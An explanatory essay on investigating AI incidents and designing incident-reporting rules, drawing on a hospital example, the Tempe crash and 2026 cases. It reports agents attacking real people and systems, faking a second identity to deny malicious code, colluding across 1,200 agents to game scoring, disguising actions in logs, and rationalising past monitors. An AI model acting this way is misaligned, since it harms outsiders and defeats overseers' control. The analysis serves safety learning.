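An investigation starts with the records, because some of them soon disappear. The hospital needs the agent's log, the chart as the agent read it, the screen the pharmacist saw, and a statement from each person before they compare memories. It also needs to keep the agent's exact model version, instructions and settings. If the supplier installs an update the next morning, nobody will be able to rerun the same model on the same chart.

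The investigators then build a timeline. For each event they record what the agent or person had to go on at that moment.

| Time | Event | What the agent or person had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | The laboratory's software attaches another patient's blood result to the chart | Nobody receives a warning |
| 02:05 | The agent doubles the dose | The new result, and an older one that contradicts it |
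| 02:20 | The pharmacist approves the dose | A screen with the new dose and the words "blood results reviewed", and 31 other changes in the queue |
| 02:40 | The nurse phones the doctor | Her memory of the dose she gave that evening |

Investigators must fill in the last column from evidence about that night, not from what everyone learned later. The pharmacist would have had to open a second screen for all 32 changes to find the contradiction, so the investigators should find out whether any pharmacist does that.

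They use the timeline to list the contributing factors, which are conditions that made the incident more likely or worse without being its only cause. This incident has at least four: the misplaced blood result, the agent's failure to question two results that disagreed, a screen that hid both results, and the long queue. A diagram of who instructs and informs whom, like the one analysts draw for STPA, can reveal others.

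The investigators test each factor by asking what would have happened without it. If the chart had shown the right blood result, the agent would have had no reason to double the dose. The pharmacist might have noticed the conflict if the screen had shown both results, and the hospital could test this in a drill. Nobody can say whether she would have looked harder with ten changes in the queue, so the report should label any answer to that question a guess.

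These answers don't establish each factor's share of the blame. The correct blood result would have prevented the mistake, and a better screen might have, but it makes no sense to call one 60% of the cause and the other 40%. The test can also miss a cause when another factor would have produced the same result. Suppose the hospital had told its pharmacists to approve anything marked "reviewed". Then neither improving the screen nor withdrawing the instruction would have changed anything on its own, but doing both might have stopped the dose.

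Each recommendation should address a factor that passed the test, name someone to carry it out, and include a way to check that it worked. "Pharmacists must be more vigilant" does none of these things. A much more useful recommendation would be: "The supplier will show conflicting blood results on the approval screen by March, and the pharmacy will then repeat the planted-error drill."

### Human error and model error

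Investigations that conclude "human error" usually stop at the last person who could have prevented the harm. That conclusion may be accurate, but if a hospital only dismisses the pharmacist who approved a harmful dose, her replacement will use the same screen and could make the same mistake. Investigators can test this by asking whether another competent pharmacist, with the same information and the same queue, would probably have approved the dose too. If so, the explanation lies in the conditions they share.

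"Model error" has the same weakness. It leaves out the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions, connected it to the prescribing system and decided who would check its work. Even if the supplier trained the agent to query conflicting blood results, the screen would still hide the agent's next mistake.

Investigators can overcorrect by leaving out individual errors. Some people are reckless, and some models have dangerous tendencies that others lack. An investigation that listed only factors such as staff rotas and screen design could leave such a model in service. Investigators should include the person's or model's error among the factors, then ask what produced it and why nothing stopped it.

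### Hindsight bias

Investigators know how the incident ended, which makes it hard for them to judge the people involved, who did not know. People who know an outcome tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely four possible outcomes had been. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory a chance of about 38%, compared with 21% among people who weren't told the result. The bias therefore doesn't depend on the reported outcome being true. The outcome people were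 told also affected which facts in the account they judged relevant.

Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect remained. Telling investigators to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. A better method would be to mix the pharmacist's screen in with ordinary cases, show them to several colleagues who have not heard about the incident, and see how many approve the dose.

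Investigators can also count the warnings that were not followed by harm. Suppose the pharmacy received 400 automatic alerts in the month before an overdose, and one concerned the drug involved. That alert looks like a clear warning when read alone, but the pharmacist who dismissed it had 399 others, and it matters how many of those looked just as serious.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The report's timeline covers both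 the software and the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", usually predicting that she will stay out of the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises a likely collision and begins a one-second delay | Is about to look up |
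| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car | Takes the wheel just before impact |

The car was doing about 43 miles per hour when the software detected the danger, and 39 when it hit Herzberg. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the delay before braking because false alarms made the car brake sharply.

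The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 43 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 55 metres to stop. The car covered that distance in just under three seconds. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, although in the dark a person might have seen her later.

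Uber had made the operator's attention more important and harder to maintain. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. One person had to watch a car that usually drove itself, a task in which attention is well known to fade, and no colleague was there to notice her phone.

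Of the possible causes, the switching off of the Volvo's own braking system best passes the counterfactual test. The manufacturer simulated 20 variations of the crash with the system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Removing the one-second delay, the most notorious flaw, might have achieved much less. Uber's software braked hard only if doing so would prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently. When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg and needed about 26 metres to stop at the software's braking limit. Even without the delay, the software would therefore probably have braked only gently, and the outcome could have been much the same.

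The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The wording gives the operator more prominence than the analysis seems to justify, but the recommendations went to Uber, government bodies and an association of vehicle regulators. Prosecutors, by contrast, decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

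### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

Investigators of the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could rerun part of the event, an option the NTSB lacked. AISI had been testing how well AI agents could break into simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* says the institute ran the tests 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

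Most of the 19 actions came from the run in which Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, so they were not 19 separate failures. Some agents also picked up accounts that others had left behind. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the Sol agent was using one of these accounts, so its two actions might not have happened without the earlier ones by Mythos 5.

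The incident began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitor built to watch these tests as they ran, so the agents had already been active for up to three days.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI's technical report listed five possible contributing factors. The number depends on how they are grouped, since AISI's public summary uses four headings and separating the conditions in the two accounts gives six.

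| Condition | What would probably have happened without it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | The agents could not have reached outsiders from the test network | Very strong |
| The developers' safeguards against hacking were off | The safeguards might have blocked some actions | Unknown |
| Faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible | Fewer agents might have gone beyond the test | Weak, since agents with correct instructions sometimes did so too |
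| Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone | Most attacks might have stopped, but not all | Moderate, from later simulations |
| No purpose-built live monitoring | Staff could have stepped in sooner | Moderate, since it depends on the monitor |
| The agent kept pursuing its goal by any route it found | It might have given up or asked for help | Moderate, since some other models attacked far less often in simulations |

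AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but it could have allowed only the sites they needed. The first row is therefore the most useful as well as the most certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

The faulty instructions may have made the behaviour more likely, but they weren't necessary for it. Chaos Labs says that a configuration error had marked the intended way into the simulated network as off limits. An agent facing an impossible task has an obvious reason to look elsewhere, but AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

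### Running the attack again

The most interesting question was what Mythos 5 had believed. It had searched the public internet for names connected with its task, and coincidences led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) quotes reasoning in which the model concluded that the website was "genuinely real", yet it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. The model may have made an honest mistake, in which case telling it that the developers were real people should have stopped it.

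Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They returned to the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. In long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far, and they added facts to that summary showing that the developer was real and unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be acceptable.

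After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope, but when it was working on the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack rate fell to 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

So the false belief fails the counterfactual test, at least in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model was engaging in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the tested models' answers, and all of them supported the view that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the developer was an AI, although many human programmers keep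 such a file. An honest but careless reasoner would probably make some mistakes in the other direction.

The explicit ban seems to have mattered much more than the facts. A sensible evaluator would therefore include one, but wouldn't rely on it as the only barrier. The ban in the experiment appeared in a summary, but an evaluator would normally put it in the original instructions, where it might have more effect.

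The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, which helps show how much "model error" can explain. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%, so the choice of model mattered. But when Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A low rate due to practical obstacles could rise once someone removes them.

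Anthropic's newer models did much better, but the improvement is hard to interpret because they also recognised much more often that researchers were testing their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32% result may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. The replays have a similar limitation, and they rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. They are still far better than speculation, because researchers can run a model through the same situation 25 times with one factor removed, which was impossible with the Uber operator and her phone.

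Anthropic, which worked with AISI on the investigation but published its own analysis, also finds causes outside the model. It attributes this incident and its own earlier ones to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, one of which is motivated reasoning. This combination affects the choice of remedy. A live monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may fail to flag an action that the agent has rationalised. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident. A monitor that flagged every message to an outsider, whatever the agent's reasoning, would avoid this problem.

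### The student and the maintainer

According to AISI, a human maintainer, the person in charge of the software project, caught the malicious code and refused it. Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had already come across the code while looking for projects to put on his CV and had posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation from one account and used a second, under the name of a German engineer, to support the denial.

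Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he did not withdraw the accusation. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the code "for security reasons".

If the maintainer would have spotted the problem alone, the project had a reliable check. Otherwise, the rejection depended on Demir, a student who happened to be passing and had an AI model to consult. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so we don't know which is true. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

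There may be another reason nobody was harmed. According to Chaos Labs, the final version of the code would not have worked outside the test network, although earlier versions could have compromised the project's users. A maintainer who approved the code early might therefore have caused much more damage than one who approved it late, so a careful investigation would assess the danger at each stage.

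### Was it foreseeable?

On 5 August, the day after AISI disclosed the incident, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing safeguards (Willison, 2026). He may well be right, but he already knew the outcome. AISI says that the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated, and that such test conditions had been common practice.

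It is fairer to judge the institute's staff by what they could have known on 24 July. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against people's intentions. Those incidents were a good reason to review the network settings, but much less reason to expect an agent to invent a German engineer. Staff had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This criticism does not depend on hindsight, because the institute could have scheduled a review without predicting any particular attack.

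The institute's planned changes mostly address the factors that passed the counterfactual test. Staff will have to justify internet access each time, new network controls will restrict where agents can go, and purpose-built monitors will be able to block actions during a test. The institute will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. The network controls are probably the most valuable change, because they will work whatever the agent believes.

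### Outsiders at OpenAI

AISI had investigated its own tests, though it planned an outside review by METR. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in outsiders sooner. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

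Many of the agents were trying to complete hacking exercises that were impossible because of faults nobody had noticed. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. AISI's incident also involved broken tasks, which makes them a more credible contributing factor in both incidents. But broken tasks don't fully explain the attack, because most people given an impossible task would not respond this way.

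The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Several important subjects were out of scope:

- earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and what it planned to change

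The resulting account details what the agents did and how they reasoned, but does not explain why the company failed to stop them. An equivalent report on the Tempe crash would have covered the software's classifications and the braking delay, but left out the single operator and the unwatched recordings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses why the safeguards failed, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the company's own account of why the safeguards failed, which is the question that most concerns management.

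The six days also show how much an investigation depends on its records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search was reasonable for finding attackers but poorly suited to learning what the other agents were doing. After the investigators pointed out the gap, the company provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators discovered only on this third visit that a word they had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. The original plan, a single two-day visit, would have left the mistake uncorrected.

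To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents that had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Some records were also false, a problem that car crash investigators seldom have with a car's log. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

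The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These analyst agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to alter Hugging Face's private code without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analyst agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. It would have been useful to have another company's model analyse a random sample, and to plant a few known events in the transcripts to see whether the analyst agents reported them.

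They also could not rerun the attack the way AISI later did. OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model that drove most of the incident, and said its own researchers could not access it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the most direct test of what would have changed its behaviour. A company could keep such a model available on an isolated machine for supervised investigation.

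OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The NTSB is in a stronger position because it can compel companies to hand over evidence and can investigate accidents without being invited.

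### The school in Minab

Outsiders have to be even more careful when officials have not published their findings. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

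Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that month that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

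These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can work exactly as its designers intended and still present old information convincingly, as the hospital's approval screen did, and the person making the final decision may have little chance of noticing that the information is old. If the intelligence was out of date, officers who used no AI might have made the same mistake, and an investigation would most need to test that possibility.

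The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets carefully either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each, and planners may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier. Judging how careful the review was would require knowing how many reviewers there were and how much time they spent.

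The records that could distinguish between these explanations probably exist. They would include the date of the information about the building, the text of any warning and the names of those who received it, what the system displayed, and how long the person who approved the strike looked at it. Investigators could show the same display to other trained officers, among displays of valid and invalid targets, and count how many would approve it. Until someone publishes such evidence, nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI selected the school, made an existing mistake harder to notice, or had no effect on the decision.

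## Which incidents are found, reported and recorded

People outside the Pentagon can't use whatever it has learned about Minab until someone publishes it. Other people can learn from an AI failure only if someone notices it, reports it, investigates it and shares the result. Some kinds of failure are more likely than others to get through each step, and these differences compound from one step to the next.

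Suppose that in one year, AI agents break into 1,000 outside computer systems, and 1,000 doctors prescribe the wrong dose because they read only the first line of an AI's answer.

| Invented example | Break-ins by agents | Misread answers |
|---|---|---|
| Happen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 600 | 50 |
| Someone reports | 300 | 10 |
| Someone investigates | 150 | 2 |
| Someone shares the result | 75 | 1 |

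The two failures are equally common, but anyone who counted published cases would think break-ins were 75 times as common. The rates are guesses, but it is realistic that break-ins would be published more often. A break-in leaves traces in network logs, and the victim may have a security team, whereas a misread answer looks like an ordinary prescribing mistake and the log contains the right dose.

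### Anthropic's searches

Break-ins can escape notice too. Anthropic found those by its own models only when OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, on 21 July 2026, prompted it to look. Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three break-ins within a day, the earliest from April. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

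That scan used an AI agent to search, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, which was earlier than the three already found.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with possible signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no other case of similar or greater severity.

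How reassuring that is depends on the share of serious incidents such a search would catch. Finding the four known cases is a weak test, because a search that catches only half of all serious incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The four were also similar, since they all came from one partner's tests. Because the first stage looked for internet access, it would probably have missed an agent that did damage inside the company's own network. Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding a few dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts, as the hospital did with wrong doses.

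The result also leaves room for milder cases. In October Anthropic disclosed several, including the visa forms and the police tip.

Searching transcripts would not find the misread dose, so someone at the hospital has to report it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that older high-risk industries make searching for near misses a formal part of monitoring, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

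Companies are hard to compare because some search for incidents more than others. One that checks 481 million transcripts will look worse than one that checks none. Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models have trouble observing incidents at all. Such a developer could have no incidents on record because its users' computers don't send it logs.

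### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The person who made a mistake often knows the most about it, but needs a reason to report it. Aviation handles this better than most industries. A pilot who misreads an instruction and descends too early, without causing harm, can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which cannot discipline her. Analysts may phone her for details. They then remove her name and other identifying information from the report, and return the strip of the form that carried her name, stamped with the date. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it. The database of reports is open to the public.

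The FAA may still learn about the descent from radar records. It can find that she broke a rule, but if she reported within ten days and produces the stamped strip, it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots who turn out not to be competent, and she loses it if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years. By giving up some penalties, the FAA lets the industry learn about mistakes that radar would never have picked up.

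AI companies lack most of these conditions. According to Matias and Zhang, New York's new law creates an office, DIGIT, that both monitors incidents and enforces the rules. The same combination of roles led the FAA to bring in NASA. Matias and Zhang also think the law gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting.

Removing names would also work less well than it does in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made that early descent, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, at roughly five. A detailed account of an unusual incident would therefore often identify the company. Removing names could still protect the engineer who misconfigured the network, but she currently has no equivalent of the stamped strip. California protects whistleblowers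 at AI companies, but whistleblowers usually report other people's conduct rather than their own mistakes.

A government can adopt the aviation system one part at a time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the recipient of reports, the reporter's anonymity and enforcement as separate choices. Sending reports to a body that cannot punish anyone would be a fairly easy first step, and a government could take it before lawmakers agree on immunity.

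### What the rules require

Reporting rules for AI differ mainly in how much has to go wrong before they apply.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | US guidance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Depends on the high-risk rules, due in December 2027 and August 2028 | Voluntary |
| Threshold | Injury, death or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's controls |
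| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No binding deadline |
| Near misses | Only some deception by models | Same as California | Outside the definition | Defines them and advises scoring their severity |
| Independent investigation | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Advises working with outside auditors and evaluators |

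Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but lawmakers have since adopted California's definition.

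State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of 2026, did not meet California's threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The visa forms and the police tip probably wouldn't meet it either, since nobody was hurt.

Article 73 covers more everyday harms, including serious harm to one patient's health, but only after they have happened. If a nurse catches a wrong dose before it is given, the supplier has nothing to report. The duty to report also applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for those systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

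A separate EU duty to report incidents already covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary, but it covers far more than the other definitions, including incidents during training. It also recommends that companies give outsiders a way to report incidents. A maintainer who receives malicious code from an agent could use this channel if he can tell whose agent it is. Axios reported in October that Anthropic's disclosures had also prompted a White House reporting mandate, which may make some of the advice mandatory.

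The two state laws apply to developers based partly on the computing power used to train their models. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, and would look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. That makes sense for hospitals, where a small model that can change insulin doses may be more dangerous than a huge one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang also want reporting to cover every organisation involved in deploying a model, because the hospital will often see a failure that the developer cannot.

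### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants governments to change the rules in seven ways:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent behind it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
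6. Pilot safe harbours, meaning limited legal protection, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second would probably have made the most difference in 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude all occurred during tests. The fourth deals with a problem at the first filter. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real computers installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from its July review. If PyPI had been able to trace the package to Claude, it could have alerted Anthropic that day.

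Regulators could receive more near-miss reports than they can read. If Anthropic passed on even 1% of the records its monitors flag, a regulator would get about 1,000 a week from one company. Regulators would therefore need a severity threshold for near misses too. The scores nuclear analysts give to events would be a useful model, even if the first versions for AI were crude.

### Candour and lawsuits

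The main objection to candid incident reports is that they can become evidence against whoever wrote them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) makes this argument, drawing on McGregor's experience as founder of the AI Incident Database. The database was meant to be one of many, with companies and governments contributing their own records, but eight years after McGregor began work on it, this largely hasn't happened. A person suing over a defective product has to establish a harm, and an incident report is a written account of one. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. That verdict would give company lawyers good reason to discourage engineers from writing down what went wrong.

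If the supplier of the hospital's adviser wrote, "We knew in March that doctors were missing the lower line," the admission would help every other supplier fix its screens. But it would be even more useful to a patient's lawyer, who could use it as evidence against the supplier.

The usual response is a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. If the protection is too broad, though, a patient harmed by an overdose could be left with no legal remedy because the company reported it promptly. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms as a backstop for regulation, with no blanket safe harbour.

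A narrower protection that covers the report but leaves the event open to lawsuits could satisfy much of both arguments. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA can pursue a violation with evidence from other sources. For US hospitals, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally makes the reports they prepare for officially listed patient safety organisations confidential and privileged, but does not extend this protection to the patient's medical record. Under such a rule for AI, a family could obtain the chart and the agent's log but not the supplier's frank explanation of them.

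This would still leave a conflict between GovAI's sixth and seventh recommendations, because lessons have to reach other companies to be useful, but a lawyer could often guess which lab a published lesson came from. It is also unclear how many more reports companies would file if they had protection. A good reason to start with a pilot is that it could measure this.

McGregor suggests that companies have their own lawyers turn incident records into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. The supplier might tell its engineers to put the patient's dose first, without mentioning the overdose. That would fix its own product, but other suppliers would have to discover the problem themselves.

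### Quick and thorough investigations

If nobody investigates a reported incident properly, the wrong cause can be recorded. In July, Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had mostly believed their targets were part of a simulation, and it was somewhat reassured that the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

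Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this. In replays much like AISI's, Mythos 5 carried on despite several signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most of its replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Someone who had read only the July report might have fixed the network without changing the models.

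Few incidents are followed up. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that only 48 of the 962 AI Incident Database entries they examined had a tagged response, such as a developer's public acknowledgement. They also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do, for example a formal investigation instead of a blog post. The Uber crash in Tempe was followed up because transport has official investigators who publish their findings.

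Detailed knowledge of causes therefore comes disproportionately from vehicle incidents and from companies that choose to give outsiders access. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and lets it hear confidential information from staff. These terms are much better than the six days investigators had at OpenAI, but they also depend on the company's consent.

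### Databases built from the news

Outsiders who want to compare many incidents mostly rely on public databases. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes one of these, the AI Incident Database, which was modelled partly on aviation's records. An engineer building a translation tool, for example, could look up past translation failures before launching it. The public submits articles, and editors check them and group those about the same event. By July 2026 the database held 1,597 incidents.

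The AI Incident Database has only a limited resemblance to aviation records, because those contain the findings of expert investigators, while its entries usually link to press articles. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that these articles rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. They argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to failures.

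The OECD runs a second collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, to give policymakers evidence about AI's negative outcomes. It groups news reports into events, and sample entries include AI-generated explanations of why an event counts as an incident. The two databases' contents differ greatly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined them with a third public collection, kept only events in which harm had occurred, and merged duplicates. Of the resulting 9,001 incidents, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

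Collecting incidents from the news favours events that journalists can discover and readers will care about. If the hospital's patient died and the family spoke to a newspaper, the overdose might enter both databases. Neither would include the dose that the nurse caught, although it had the same cause. The databases would also omit the thousands of nights on which doctors used the adviser safely, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from the entries.

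Editors' habits also affect the count. In its roundup for May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed a cluster of new reports from Kosovo and many about self-driving vehicles. Some of the new entries came from older coverage. The editors warned readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. A sudden rise in monthly entries could therefore reflect editors clearing a backlog rather than an increase in failures.

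### What companies tell investors

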